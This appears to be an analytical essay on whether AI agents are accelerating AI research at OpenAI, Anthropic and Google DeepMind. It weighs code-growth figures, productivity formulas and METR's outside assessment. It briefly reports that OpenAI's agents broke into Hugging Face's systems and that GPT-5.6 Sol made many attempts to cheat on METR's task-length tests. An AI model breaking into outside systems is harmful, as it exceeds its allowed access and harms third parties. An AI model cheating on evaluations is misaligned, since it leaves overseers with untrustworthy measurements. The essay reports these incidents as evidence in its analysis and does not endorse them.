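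The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level in August 2026 since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over that period, so agents may not be the only cause of the increase. The company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than any of these measures.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about research. (Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions.) He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI made nothing else faster. In the simplest version of his model:

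*researcher speed-up = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)*

This gives 8^0.5, or 2.8. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and everything else a researcher does, such as planning, reading results and talking to colleagues. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, an elasticity of zero, researchers could use at most twice as much code, because even if coding took no time, they would have only twice as many hours for the other work.

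The eightfold increase is therefore evidence against the strictest kind of bottleneck. Kwa thinks the elasticity is probably at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean researchers write code more than 23 times faster and spend less than 17% of their time on it. But the "other work" in his model includes a lot besides judgment, so the result doesn't show how easily code can replace a good choice of question.

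By a mathematical coincidence, the elasticity hardly affects the answer when code rises about eightfold, but it matters much more when code rises 45-fold. The right-hand column below applies Kwa's formulas to the newer figure.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Researcher speed-up if code rises 8-fold | Researcher speed-up if code rises 45-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
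| 2 | 2.9 | 12.2 |

The top right entry would require researchers to write code about 550 times faster than by hand, which is hard to believe. Either code can replace other work more easily than assumed in that entry, or much of the new code is less valuable than the old code was.

Kwa gives reasons to suspect that the growth in code overstates the speed-up. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is wordier by a factor of 1.83, the central estimate, its eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the researcher speed-up to about 2. People also have agents write code they would not otherwise have written. Kwa's colleagues at METR, for example, have redone a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Writing code with agents is also fun, so people may write more than is necessary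 for the research. Kwa's central estimate for the second quarter was a speed-up of about 2.5.

Faster researchers don't speed up research by the same factor, because they also need computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

*research speed-up = (increase in labor)^0.55 × (increase in research computing)^0.45*

An eightfold rise in code makes researchers only 2.8 times faster, because coding is only part of their job. With the same amount of computing power, that speeds up research only 1.8 times, because experiments need chips. The same calculation for the 45-fold figure gives a research speed-up of roughly 2 to 4 times. An enormous increase in code can therefore coincide with a modest increase in progress, even without a hard limit on what people can decide.

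Estimates differ, however, on how much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up overall AI progress. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers about five times faster would be enough. If so, the staff's estimate would have put Anthropic close to a doubling already.

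### Is AI progress faster?

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research have risen during 2026. In April it described the effect as well short of a doubling and "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", as the bottleneck argument predicts. In its August risk report, the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that the company was less confident than before, because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

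The public version made the gap to 2 look larger than it was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. But Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, had already found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It considered the report's staff survey weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic also has incentives both to overstate and to understate its progress. Fast progress appeals to investors, but under the company's safety policy, a doubling of the pace that AI plausibly caused would count as "dramatically accelerated progress" and call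 for more safeguards.

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

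Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

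Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the data from public models alone. Including the newer, unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably helped to start it in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Progress has also sped up before without agents doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length and ten months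 before Anthropic released Claude Code. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, so the new acceleration comes on top of the earlier one.

The index is also a limited measure of research judgment. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Models could be improving at those tasks twice as fast as before while their ability to choose a research question improves at the old rate, or at another rate that nobody has measured.

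Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

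This is the clearest case so far of automated coding without faster progress, but it may not have lasted long. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Automation may have started to speed up progress between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking more loosely in an interview than the company did in its report. An update to the internal index would help show which is right.

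In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its expected date for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. The update came out five days after METR's assessment and may rely on much of the same data, so it shouldn't count as an independent measurement.

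### Judgment or computing power?

If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, the need for human judgment hasn't prevented a speedup. But human judgment could still be a bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, the pace could double even if people still did up to half of the original work at their old speed.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the researchers must have sped up far more than that. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Her argument has three steps:

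1. A model's abilities depend on better methods and on more training compute. If AI has doubled overall progress through methods alone, methods must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two are equally important and computing power for experiments hasn't grown faster than usual, labor must have increased by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times.
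3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the gain in labor has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, and the 45-fold rise in code is consistent with a gain of anywhere from 3.7 to 12 times. If researchers really do ten days' work in a day, either they spend little of their time on decisions or AI is speeding up the decisions too.

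The weak point is the assumption about computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labor and research computing doubles progress (2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2), while doubling progress through labor alone would take 3.5 times as much labor. If both doubled, labor would account for 55% of the gain. Since 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, AI would be responsible for less than half of the acceleration.

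METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain what it found, but Tadepalli's point is about the chips that run experiments. He argues from what a sensible company would do, and Anthropic hasn't published what it did. If Anthropic bought more chips because agents gave it more experiments worth running, some of the gain from those chips is also an effect of automation.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power is scarce. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the next week, computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. The figures don't show how useful those experiments were, and a team short of good ideas would probably have used the freed computing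 power too.

### Review, delay and poor measures

Human review of code is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, although an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change first. Anthropic calculated that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, so people still have many to find. Reviewing code takes some judgment, but a different kind from choosing a research direction, and better tests could replace more of the human review. Anthropic's staff have also produced far more ideas and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue. It may have too few people to choose among them or too few chips to try them.

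Some of the gains may not have appeared yet. A model that a company finishes in October reflects months of earlier work, and Anthropic's code per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second and third quarters. If delay explains much of the gap, progress should speed up further in early 2027 even if agents don't improve. Safety measures could hide this effect, because a pause in training slows progress however good the research is. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

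The usual ways of measuring the speed-up have also become less reliable. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the comparison with newer tools, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who did take part were probably the people AI helped least. METR thinks the real speed-up has grown since 2025, but describes its new data as only very weak evidence of how much.

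Tests of the models have a similar problem. When METR measured the length of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time, the result depended on how it treated the model's many attempts to cheat. Counting them as failures gave 11 hours, leaving them out gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Measurements this uncertain make it hard to detect a twofold change in the pace of progress.

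Companies already have records that could help to separate the explanations.

| Main reason for the gap | What a company's records should show |
|---|---|
| Judgment | Finished results wait for someone to decide what to do next, and a falling share of experiments leads to changes the company adopts |
| Computing power | Approved experiments wait for chips |
| Review | Finished code waits for approval |
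| Delay | The number of adopted improvements rises first, and model scores follow months later |
| Poor measures | People soon delete or never use much of the new code, and progress looks different on tests that developers haven't seen |

Waiting times alone could mislead, since agents can fill any queue with poor experiments. A stronger test would build on Ho and Whitfill's proposal to vary computing budgets at random. A company could randomly give some teams more chips, others more reviewers and others more time from its best researchers, then count how many of each team's improvements still help at full scale. If extra chips helped much more than extra time from the best researchers, judgment would not be the main limit. Anthropic could publish the waiting times and the trial's results without revealing the methods it wants to keep from competitors.
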